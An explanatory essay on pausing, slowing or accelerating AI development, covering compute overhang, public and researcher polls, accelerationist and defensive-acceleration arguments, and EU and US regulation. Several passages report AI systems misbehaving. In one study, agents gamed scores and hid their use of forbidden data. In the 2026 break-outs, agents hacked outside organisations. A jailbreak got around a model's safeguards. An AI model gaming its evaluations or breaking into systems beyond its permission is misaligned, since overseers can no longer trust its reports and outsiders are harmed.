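If companies keep adding chips during the pause and no limit follows it, developers can go from 1 unit to 16 as soon as it ends. Training is then as large as it would have been without the pause, and nobody has been able to study a model trained with 4 units. If the stock of chips stays constant, or if a limit follows the pause, there is no jump, and developers reach every later level two years later than they otherwise would have.

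A real pause would probably fall between these cases. Companies would still buy chips to run their existing models, but they might buy fewer if they could not train larger ones. Preparing a much larger training run also takes months of engineering, so the jump after a pause would not be instant. Know-how is harder to freeze than hardware, because researchers can develop better training methods on small models that the rules allow.

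A short pause creates little overhang. If compute quadruples every year, it doubles in six months, so the six-month pause that the letter's signatories wanted would have allowed at most a doubling of compute when it ended. A larger overhang already existed in 2023 because the largest technology companies could have chosen to scale up training much faster. They were worth around a trillion dollars, while the final training run of a leading language model cost about 40 million dollars.

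An open-ended halt gets harder to enforce the longer it lasts. As chips and methods improve, breaking the rule gets cheaper every year and more people can afford to do it. PauseAI's suggested limits on hardware and publication address this problem, but they require controlling far more research.

### Careful developers, rivals and secrecy

A voluntary pause restrains only the developers who agree to it, and those are likely to be the ones who worry most about safety. Suppose a careful developer is eight months ahead of a reckless one. If the careful developer pauses for six months and the reckless one doesn't, the lead shrinks to two months, which leaves the careful developer much less time to test a dangerous model before a competitor releases something similar.

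This objection doesn't apply to a slowdown that binds everyone equally. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* describes a way to achieve this without a law. Employees of frontier developers would publicly promise to walk away from their work, but the promise would take effect only if a set number of employees at every frontier developer in the world signed it, so nobody would have to stop while a competitor carried on. The plan's weakness is that if too few employees sign at the least cautious developer, nobody anywhere has to stop.

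Countries face the same problem. PauseAI concedes in *Mitigating pause failures* that a national pause could leave an uncooperative rival to build the first AGI. It compares the situation to a tragedy of the commons, since each country gains a great deal from continuing while the whole world shares the risk, and it proposes a treaty as the solution. Yet its 2024 proposal also urged the United States, or even California alone, to pause immediately because virtually all leading AI companies were there.

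That advice has become harder to defend. According to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026), the performance gap between American and Chinese models had almost closed by March 2026, when Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7%. But a small difference in scores can represent months of work, and private investors put 23 times as much money into AI in the United States as in China in 2025. The United States might therefore lose its lead during a six-month pause but keep the means to recover it. A pause of several years would be much riskier in this respect.

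Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that President Donald Trump resisted a slowdown because he feared China would gain an advantage, while leaders of frontier AI companies were calling for one. This fear should count for more if the main danger is that a hostile government will misuse AI, since losing the lead would then be a serious loss. But if the main danger is that nobody will be able to control the AI, the outcome is terrible whichever country builds it, so the United States and China have a reason to stop together.

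A pause might also lead developers to hide more of their work. They would struggle to hide a large training run, but they could conceal its results more easily. If a rule applied to models above a certain level of capability, companies would have a reason to test their models less thoroughly, understate what the models can do and publish less. Outsiders would then know less about AI during the pause than they did before it.

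In 2023, the letter's signatories asked for a verifiable pause, but the means of verification were still missing more than three years later. In another letter, which Fortune (2026) reported on in July, AI researchers wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools.

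### The benefits that a delay postpones

Delaying AI also delays any benefits it would bring, such as new medicines. In the meantime, people remain exposed to pandemics and wars that more capable AI might help to prevent, and criminals have longer to misuse existing models. These losses are central to the case that advocates of acceleration make.

The letter's signatories answered that society could enjoy a long "AI summer" with the systems it already had. People do take years to find good uses for a new model, and PauseAI would let narrow medical systems develop freely, but a delay would still postpone any benefit that requires a more capable general model.

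Whether a delay is justified depends heavily on its length. Suppose that more advanced AI would save a million lives a year. A six-month pause would then lead to 500,000 deaths. With eight billion people alive, reducing the chance of extinction by one hundredth of a percentage point would save 800,000 lives on average, so a pause that achieved this would be justified. A ten-year halt would lead to ten million deaths and would have to reduce the chance of extinction by at least an eighth of a percentage point. That is still a small reduction, but nobody can measure such probabilities precisely enough to know whether a given delay would achieve it.

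### A pause now, a pause in reserve, or a slower pace

The objections do not apply equally to every kind of delay. The 2023 letter called for a short pause that would start immediately. Countries could instead agree on a pause in advance and begin it only when a danger sign appears. *New AI safety treaty paper out!* (Otto, 2025) presents such a plan from the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign organisation. Under its proposed Conditional AI Safety Treaty, countries would pause AI once AI safety institutes, which evaluate advanced models, determined that risks such as loss of control had become unacceptable. A third option is to slow progress steadily without stopping it, and the researchers of July 2026 wanted the tools to do this.

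| Objection | Six-month pause now | Pause held ready for a danger sign | Steady slowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overhang | Weak, since little builds up | Stronger the longer the pause lasts | Weak while the limit holds and covers chips |
| Careful developers lose most | Strong if the pause is voluntary | Strong if only careful developers look for danger signs | Strong if voluntary, and worse each year |
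| Rivals overtake | Moderate | Strong, since the most valuable models are at stake | Strong without an international agreement |
| Work goes into hiding | Weak, since waiting is easier than hiding | Strong, since developers know which results would stop them | Moderate, since the motive to hide persists |
| Benefits forgone | Weak | None until the pause begins, then it depends on the length | Grows every year |

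A short pause now avoids most of the objections, but six months is very little time for research or legislation. If the pause comes too early, it also uses up political goodwill before models closely resemble the dangerous ones.

A pause held in reserve would probably come when delay is most useful, and it has few drawbacks until then. However, somebody has to recognise the danger sign, and Yudkowsky warned that a laboratory could cross a critical line without knowing it. A government that signed the treaty years earlier may also hesitate to pause, because a model that alarms the safety institutes is likely to have great commercial and military value.

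A steady slowdown can begin without any sign of danger. If training compute grows twofold a year instead of fourfold, each level of compute takes twice as long to reach. But the added time is spread over the whole period, including years when it may do little good. To keep the slowdown steady, regulators must also measure progress continually and keep adjusting the limit as training methods improve.

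### What the public wants

Opinion polls indicate whether voters would accept a slowdown, though not whether it would make anyone safer. Most recent polls on the subject come from the United States. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) presents a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre connected with the Associated Press. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives the answers to a very similar question. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* cover questions about possible remedies. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) describes a Fox News poll in which people had to choose between caution and competition with China.

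| Source | Date and sample | Question, in substance | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labow | September 2026, 2,140 adults | Is AI technology in the US developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | Too quickly 64%, about right a quarter, too slowly 8% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026, adults | Which of four options is closest to your view of what US AI companies should do? | Slow down 47%, stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated 30% |
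| Pew Research Center | February 2026, adults | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | Too quickly 63%, about right 19%, too slowly 2%, not sure 16% |
| Balara | December 2025, registered voters | Should the US develop AI carefully to manage risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China? | Carefully 8 in 10, rapidly 2 in 10 |
| Verasight | July and August 2025, 1,509 adults | Do you support a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place? | In favour 67%, opposed 16%, not sure 17% |

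Large majorities are uneasy about the speed of AI, but when Quinnipiac offered both slowing and stopping, slowing was clearly more popular. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Americans also wanted to slow development but not stop it. Verasight found two-thirds in favour of a pause, but its question attributed the idea to "some experts" and mentioned no drawbacks. Common Dreams reports that more than two-thirds of US voters agree with a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The proposal combines a pause until guardrails exist with a complete ban on superintelligence, so the figure doesn't show how many people would support the pause alone.

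Much of the support for slowing down is support for rules. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* describes a Gallup survey in which 80% of US adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred to develop it as quickly as possible with fewer rules. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that voters in June 2026 chose mandatory safety and security standards over every alternative the pollsters offered.

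People also have different reasons for thinking that AI is moving too fast. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Ortutay and Sanders report that about eight in ten adults wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority, and almost as many wanted the same for protecting workers. A Minnesota truck driver they interviewed was mainly afraid of losing his job, which a pause that ended once AI could be safely controlled would not prevent. Slightly less than half of adults considered competition with China very important, which suggests that Trump's objection persuades a minority.

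The results of older polls depended heavily on the wording. In a Public First poll, listed in AI Impacts' collection of early US surveys, 33% wanted to slow AI development, 11% wanted to accelerate it and 39% wanted to keep the same pace. When Data for Progress asked people to choose between a message for slowing down and a message against it, 56% agreed with the message for slowing down. In January 2024, respondents to the survey in Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* read that faster development would bring better lives and richer economies, and that slower development would reduce safety risks. After reading both arguments, 47% leaned towards slowing down and 24% towards speeding up.

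Worry about the speed of AI development has probably grown since 2023. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 49% of respondents thought it was too fast that year. In the two polls of 2026, 63% and 64% thought so. The pollsters and questions differ, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

### What AI researchers want

Researchers are much more divided. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts when people should build AGI, which he defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. They could answer never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, or as fast as possible. Most safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon", whereas people in industry gave more varied answers, and a sizeable group of them favoured rapid development. The comparison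 between professions is weak because it rests on only about ten safety researchers and 18 people from industry.

Field's more useful finding is that experts who wanted AGI soon were more confident that people can control AI. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave an average of 3.4 to the statement that people can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, while those who never wanted AGI gave it 1.8. People who think control is easy see little to gain from a delay, so evidence about control could change their minds about speed.

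Researchers also expect more good from AI than the public does. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024. Of the researchers, 9% thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% in a survey of the British public. Asked what worried them most, 3% named existential risk, 11% malicious use and 10% misuse. Someone who worries most about disinformation may still think extinction possible, however, so these answers don't measure how likely researchers think it is.

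*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest survey with a direct question about the speed of AI progress, conducted in 2023. The 2,778 researchers who responded were 15% of those contacted. More than half thought there was at least a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to extinction or something similarly bad. Respondents were also asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. That assumption removed the objections that a slowdown would hold back careful developers and help their rivals. Even so, 5% chose "much slower" and 30% "somewhat slower", while 27% chose the current speed, 23% "somewhat faster" and 16% "much faster".

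## From 2022 to 2026: the case for acceleration, unrestricted and defensive

The researchers in the 2023 survey who wanted AI to advance faster had allies in Silicon Valley. In May 2022, four people writing under pseudonyms published a newsletter that contains the earliest known mention of effective accelerationism (e/acc). One of them, "Beff Jezos", later turned out to be Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. The founders argue from thermodynamics that the universe tends towards disorder, that living things hasten this by consuming energy, and that a civilisation with AGI could consume far more. They conclude that people should speed up this growth. But the existence of a natural tendency doesn't mean that people ought to further it. The movement's supporters also make more practical arguments.

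Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in technology companies, gathered most of these arguments in one essay, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He lists "existential risk" among the names for a campaign "against technology and against life", but he doesn't explain why AI would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

The case for acceleration combines four claims: markets choose technologies better than planners do, delay leads to deaths, AI will protect people from other dangers, and a democracy must build advanced AI before a dictatorship does. Any one of them could be true even if the others are false.

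### Markets as the guide

Andreessen takes the first argument from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Knowledge of what people need and what things cost to make is scattered among millions of buyers and sellers. No planner can collect it all, but prices summarise it, so profits draw entrepreneurs towards useful work and losses drive out failures. Andreessen compares this to natural selection among ideas. He also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep only about 2% of the value their technologies create, while the rest goes to society. Many e/acc supporters apply the same reasoning to safety and expect AGIs that compete in a market to behave better than AGIs under government control.

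The argument works best when buyers can judge a product and suffer the consequences if it is bad. It is weaker when the harm falls on other people, because the price doesn't include that harm. A company whose model helped somebody start a pandemic could lose no more than its own value, and everyone else would bear the remaining damage. The argument also relies on learning from failure, which is possible only if people survive the failure.

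Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, wrote *My techno-optimism* (2023), an essay that Fortune (2023) described as a response to Andreessen. Buterin agrees that new technology often solves the problems that older technology caused, but he denies that this happens automatically. For example, the ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it, and solar panels improved so much because decades of concern about the climate led governments and companies to fund the research.

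Competition may also favour technologies that leave people worse off, as Kulveit et al. fear in "Gradual Disempowerment". Andreessen answers the worry about jobs with the principle of comparative advantage. Even a worker who is worse at everything can find useful work, because the better worker's time is more valuable elsewhere. But the principle doesn't determine how much the work will pay. If AI became plentiful enough to do a person's daily work for a dollar, few employers would pay a person much more than a dollar a day.

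The market argument would look weaker if wages fell sharply while the economy boomed, or if developers kept their customers and investors after their systems seriously harmed outsiders. It would look much stronger if safer developers quickly took business from careless ones.

### The cost of delay

Andreessen believes any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and he calls the deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". His examples include deaths from car crashes, pandemics and accidents in war. Buterin rejects much of Andreessen's manifesto but shares this concern. In *My techno-optimism*, he points out that the rise in life expectancy over the past century far outweighs even the losses of the world wars, and he criticises American drug regulators for delaying treatments.

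The number of lives lost to a delay depends on what limits medical progress. If the limits are clinical trials, factories and hospitals, delaying AI by a year would delay cures by less than a year. The argument against delay would be weaker if much better models made little difference to death rates, or if narrow medical systems, which even PauseAI would allow, provided most of the benefit.

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) calculated a far larger loss from delay and then explained why it was no reason to hurry. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10^13 stars. With very advanced technology, the energy of one star might power computers that perform 10^42 operations a second. A human brain performs perhaps 10^17, so each star could support 10^25 simulated minds, and all the stars together 10^38. If each life lasts a century, every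 century of delay loses 10^38 possible lives, or roughly 10^29 a second.

Bostrom made a more cautious estimate for readers who doubt that a computer could simulate a person. If ten billion biological humans could live around each star, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people. Every second of delay would then lose more than ten trillion possible lives.

These numbers seem to demand the greatest possible speed, but extinction would lose all of the possible lives, while a delay loses only the earliest ones. Suppose that civilisation could flourish for T years if it started now, and that it has a probability p of surviving long enough to start. Starting D years late leaves T − D years. If the delay raises the chance of survival from p to p + r, it is worthwhile when

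(p + r) × (T − D) > p × T

which means that D must be less than r × T / (p + r). Galaxies last for billions of years, so let T be one billion. If the delay raises the chance of survival from 80% to 81%, it is worthwhile as long as it lasts less than about 12 million years. Bostrom gives a similar figure: reducing existential risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of over 10 million years. A ten-year pause would need to reduce the risk by less than a millionth of a percentage point.

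The number of lives lost each second cancels out of this comparison. The conclusion depends on the future being vastly longer than the delay. It also depends on moral premises, including that creating more happy people is good, so it is a loss if they never exist, and that a life in a million years counts as much as a life today. The calculation also assumes that the delay ends and does not create other dangers.

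### If only people now alive count

Somebody who cares only about people now alive would reject the premise about creating additional people, since on this view nobody is worse off for never having existed. Bostrom recognised in 2003 that such a person would have to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk of dying of old age before advanced medicine arrives, and he thought this would give them a reason to favour speed.

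Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, worked out what this view implies. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence. With it, medicine might keep everyone's annual risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence kills everyone with probability x, it raises average life expectancy when

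(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

so the launch increases life expectancy even if the chance that it kills everyone is as high as 97%.

The threshold is so high mainly because Bostrom assumes that AI will end ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would fall to 33%. The calculation also compares launching immediately with never launching. When Bostrom allows safety to improve over time, waiting is often worthwhile, though usually for less than ten years. In many cases, the best option in his model is to develop AGI quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully.

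Maximising average life expectancy also means treating a 3% chance of living 1,400 years, with a 97% chance of dying now, as slightly better than 40 certain years. Few people would take that gamble. Bostrom's more elaborate models give less weight to each additional year of life, but high risks are often still acceptable under them. People who care whether humanity continues after their own deaths would accept less risk.

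The two moral views set very different standards for a delay. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8% of the world's population. If superintelligence would prevent all these deaths, and only people now alive count, a one-year delay must reduce the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points to save more lives than it loses. On the premises of "Astronomical Waste", a reduction of a ten-millionth of a percentage point is enough. Two people who agree on every fact about AI could therefore differ by a factor of nearly eight million on how much a year's delay must reduce the risk.

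### Protection from other dangers

In a 2023 interview with UnHerd, Nick Bostrom said it would be a tragedy if people never developed advanced AI, and he saw a small but growing chance that fear would stop them. He thought people still worried too little about AI, but he was concerned that the reaction might go too far.

He also said he would prefer AI to arrive before any radical advance in biotechnology or nanotechnology, because AI that goes well might protect people from the other two, whereas if it comes last, humanity has to survive all three. Suppose each technology carries a 10% risk of extinction. The total risk is about 27% if humanity faces all three, but 10% if it faces only AI. If hurrying raises the risk from AI to 30%, however, it is safer to let AI come last.

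Only the protection that AI adds to other measures should count in favor of this argument. Disease monitoring and better vaccines, for example, could reduce the danger from biotechnology without superintelligence. More capable AI may also help attackers before it helps defenders, as the experiment that produced 40,000 candidate chemical weapons suggests. If models continued to help attackers more than defenders as they improved, accelerating AI would be a poor way to reduce other risks.

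Andreessen is more worried about stagnation. He argues that populations are shrinking and natural resources are limited, so technology is the only lasting source of growth. Without growth, he expects people to fight over what already exists until society collapses. This reason for accelerating AI in particular would be undermined if the economy grew steadily without more advanced AI.

Stagnation also matters on Bostrom's 2003 premises, because a civilisation that never advanced would lose almost as much as one that died out. So to be justified, a pause with a 1% chance of becoming permanent would have to reduce extinction risk by more than one percentage point. This is a serious objection to open-ended halts, though permanent bans have been rare.

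### The race to be first

Andreessen argues that democracies depend on technology for their economic and military strength and will lose to autocratic rivals if they fall behind. According to Buterin's *d/acc* (2025), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner has proposed that the United States race to gain a decisive advantage in AI and then effectively force China to accept limits on its computers.

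The plan requires the United States to gain a large lead, keep control of the AI, and remain democratic while holding unprecedented power. China must also be unable to steal the technology or sabotage it in the meantime. Buterin thinks the plan could combine the dangers of a race with those of centralised power, and he prefers limits that apply equally to everyone. In 2023 he had objected that people enthusiastic about American military technology assume the United States will reliably be on the right side of future conflicts.

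Whether racing makes sense also depends on how bad a victory by the rival would be. Suppose that without a race there is a 10% chance that people lose control of AI, and that if they keep control there is a 40% chance that the autocratic rival gets it first. Racing cuts the rival's chance to 20% but doubles the chance of losing control to 20%, because everyone has less time for safety. With these numbers, racing is worthwhile only if a victory by the rival would be more than half as bad as a loss of control.

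The shrinking gap between American and Chinese models suggests that speed alone may not secure a decisive advantage. The case for racing would weaken if evidence emerged that rivals would accept verifiable limits, or if the leading developers again failed to contain their own systems.

### Defensive acceleration

Buterin accepts that delay does serious harm, but he wants people to choose which technologies to speed up. In *My techno-optimism* he called this approach d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. It builds on the principle of differential technological development and divides protective technologies into four areas.

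| Area | Danger | Examples of what Buterin would speed up |
|---|---|---|
| Physical infrastructure | War and broken supply chains | Satellite internet, tools for living without distant suppliers |
| Biology | Natural and engineered pandemics | Air filters, ultraviolet light that kills germs, wastewater monitoring, vaccines that people can make locally |
| Computer security | Attacks in which the attacker is easy to identify | Secure chips and operating systems, cryptographic proofs that protect privacy |
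| Information | Deception in which people disagree about who is at fault | Community Notes, a fact-checking system that favours notes approved by users across the political spectrum |

Buterin judges a technology partly by whether it makes attack or defence easier. Better defence saves lives, and he argues that it also helps free societies survive. His example is Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard to invade and helped it keep a very decentralised government. Good defences also reduce the need for coercion. Secure software gives the police less reason to invade people's privacy in pursuit of hackers, and quick access to vaccines gives governments less reason to restrict people's movements.

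His other test is whether a technology spreads power or concentrates it. He fears that AI could let a handful of people watch and control an entire country, because they would no longer need thousands of officials and soldiers who might refuse orders. Authorities can also create the danger themselves. In *d/acc* he notes that government-funded research may have caused the Covid pandemic. He therefore rejects the kind of universal surveillance Bostrom described in his vulnerable world hypothesis. The air filters and secure chips he favors would also be much harder to turn against the people they protect than the planetary shield Bill Joy rejected.

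However, many technologies help both attackers and defenders. A program that finds security flaws helps developers repair them and criminals exploit them. If the developer uses it before releasing the software, it mainly helps defence. Once a million computers run the software, a criminal needs only one that its owner has failed to update. Which side the program favours therefore depends on who gets it first and how quickly repairs spread.

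Buterin admits that the classification is imperfect and that a technology's role may change over time. He compares defence to freedom, an idea that remains useful although people disagree about its limits. This answer is reasonable for air filters, which have almost no use in an attack, but much less helpful for general-purpose AI, which can design a vaccine or a virus. Buterin wanted developers to build AI as a tool that responds closely to its user rather than as an autonomous agent, but by December 2026 the leading models worked as agents.

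Buterin also wants a way to choose which projects to fund without relying on a central agency. He has proposed having jurors compare pairs of projects, with competing AI models using the jurors' answers to estimate the value of many other projects.

### When there is too little time for defences

The criticism Buterin found most compelling was that defences might take too long. If AGI is three years away and superintelligence six, nobody will have time to fit air filters in most buildings or rewrite most insecure software. In *d/acc* he responded by supporting legal liability for harm that AI causes, first for users and also for the companies that develop or offer the models. He suggested that the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks could also be liable, which would give them a strong reason to secure it.

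If liability was not enough, Buterin would want the ability to reduce the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would keep running only if three international bodies gave approval every week. Each approval would apply to all the chips or none, so a government could not exempt its own military. He sees the reduction as a way to gain time for defences, because work that needs a supercomputer today may run on a laptop five years later. His proposal creates a central point of control, which is in some tension with his second test, though no single body could authorise the chips.

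### Can AI speed up safety research?

Faster AI development would be less dangerous if it also sped up safety research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, agreeing with users who are wrong, and obeying harmful requests that use tricks to get around safeguards.

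For each problem, agents first surveyed earlier research. Five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 then proposed training methods and tried each one on a small model for about half an hour. Each method's score came from three to five safety tests. The agents shared their results and could continue for up to 48 hours. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten problems, the highest-scoring method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had not seen. The improvements largely carried over to longer simulated conversations and to models up to 4.7 times as large.

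Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours developing their own methods. Their ideas covered seven of the problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake them, and each agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The experiment therefore shows that agents can search through many methods cheaply, but not that they have better ideas than people who are free to experiment.

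Monitoring also detected cheating by agents in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, and others hid their use of forbidden data. Anthropic adds that nobody tested whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

Chen and colleagues chose problems that researchers can already measure, but much safety research has no such tests, especially research on systems that do not exist yet. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that AI agents could produce convincing research with systematic errors that neither the agents nor their human supervisors notice. Developers would then believe that a dangerous system was safe, even if no agent had tried to deceive them.

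Judging which research is worth doing is one of the hard-to-measure tasks. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how often AI models chose the same proposal as experienced researchers in 92 pairs of safety research proposals. The researchers discussed their disagreements before final scoring, and the test includes only pairs on which they had strong opinions. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher and 50% for random guessing. With only 92 pairs, the model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 70%.

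A much larger test outside safety research found a similar weakness. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with later papers by human researchers in the same fields. The models were better at finding the directions researchers would pursue than at turning them into concrete approaches. Similarity to later papers is an imperfect measure of quality, since a good original idea would score badly. But human experts who didn't know who had written the proposals also rated the AI's work lower, and gave the lowest ratings to ideas that appeared in no human paper.

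If AI speeds up only the measurable part of safety research, the rest will limit overall progress. Suppose again that a dangerous system will arrive in four years and that the safety work will take six. If AI does the measurable half of that work ten times as fast, the work takes 3.3 years and is ready in time. But if AI also speeds up capabilities research so that the dangerous system arrives in two years, the safety work finishes 1.3 years too late. Even if AI could do its half instantly, the other half would still take three years, and the work would finish a year too late.

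## From 2023 to 2026: regulation as a brake and as a way of steering

Better safety research makes people safer only if developers apply it, and a company racing its competitors may decide that doing so would slow it down too much. Regulation can require all of them to apply it. Rules aimed at catastrophic risk usually have four parts. A trigger determines which models the rules cover, normally an amount of training compute or a dangerous capability. The developers of those models have duties, such as assessing risks, testing the model, preventing its theft and reporting incidents. An authority checks that they comply, and those that don't face sanctions.

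Whether such rules slow AI down depends largely on whether a developer may train its next model while it waits for approval. Suppose a company finishes a new model every six months, and a new law adds a one-month review before release. If the company can train its next model during the review, each model reaches the public a month late, but the company still finishes seven models in three and a half years. If it must wait for the review to end before training again, each cycle takes seven months and it finishes only six models in that time.

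Rules can also change the direction of development without changing its speed. If a company can't sell a model that helps people make biological weapons, it will put more work into safeguards, but it may train new models as often as before.

### One model under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could enforce them only from 2 August 2026.

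The AI Act covers any company that offers a model to customers in Europe, wherever it has its headquarters. Under the current text of *Article 51*, published by the AI Act Service Desk, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", roughly a danger of large-scale harm that comes with the most capable models. This threshold is a tenth of California's, so an American company's model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would exceed only the European one. The Commission can also put a model below the European threshold in the same class if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent.

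The compliance guide *EU AI Act* summarises the duties. Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on the model, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training material. Because this model is above the threshold, the company must also evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. None of these duties limits how large the company's next model can be or when training can start.

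A voluntary code of practice gives companies a way to show that they comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta has not, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Companies that do not sign can expect more questions from the Commission.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the increasingly strong steps the Commission's AI Office can take if the Commission suspects a failure. The office can demand documents. If these don't settle the matter, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code. It can then require the company to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the European market. A company may instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make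 legally binding.

A company that breaks the main rules, withholds information from the AI Office or refuses it access to a model can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. But if a company sees a one-in-ten chance of the maximum fine, its expected cost is only 0.3% of turnover, which may be less than it would earn by releasing a model early. The threat of losing access to the European market is probably a stronger deterrent.

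The AI Office has few people for this work. Soares reports that it had 145 staff in July 2026, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission had asked for 38 more staff. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, thought the office should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models.

### The first test of the Act

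The break-outs of summer 2026 soon tested these powers. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had broken into three outside organisations. Both companies volunteered documents about the incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information.

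People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The investigations could open that month or slip to January. Publicly, the Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

The Act may not cover either incident, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. The Commission might argue that the companies failed to assess risks properly during their internal research, but legal experts doubt that the Act reaches that far. If they are right, a company could keep a dangerous model in its laboratory for months without violating the Act, even if the model attacked outsiders. Mackenzie Arnold of the institute LawAI wants mandatory incident reports and more government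 insight into how companies use models internally.

### State laws and a voluntary federal framework

The first major attempt at regulation in the United States failed. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of very large models to adopt safety protocols and be able to shut the models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

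Later state laws required less of developers. California's SB 53 (2025), New York's RAISE Act (2025) and Illinois's SB 315 (2026) are mainly transparency laws. Developers must disclose how they manage risks and report serious incidents, but they don't need a regulator's approval before releasing a model.

The federal government became more involved after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding security flaws. On 2 June President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which told officials to design a voluntary framework. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking abilities. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners, whom officials help choose. The order also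 rules out using these provisions to create a licensing requirement.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used its existing power over exports to bar all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government gave no specific written details of its concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration in which the technique helped find a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that treating every such weakness as a reason for recall "would essentially halt all new model deployments" by frontier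 developers. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in this conclusion, but the government published no evidence that would let outsiders check it.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. According to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*, the department did so after Anthropic added more safeguards. The intervention therefore acted as a brake for 18 days and also changed the product.

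OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In early August officials completed the voluntary framework but did not publish it. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reports that the framework covers only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, mainly those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. American models that anyone can download are exempt, even though developers can't recall downloaded copies.

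### Is this licensing?

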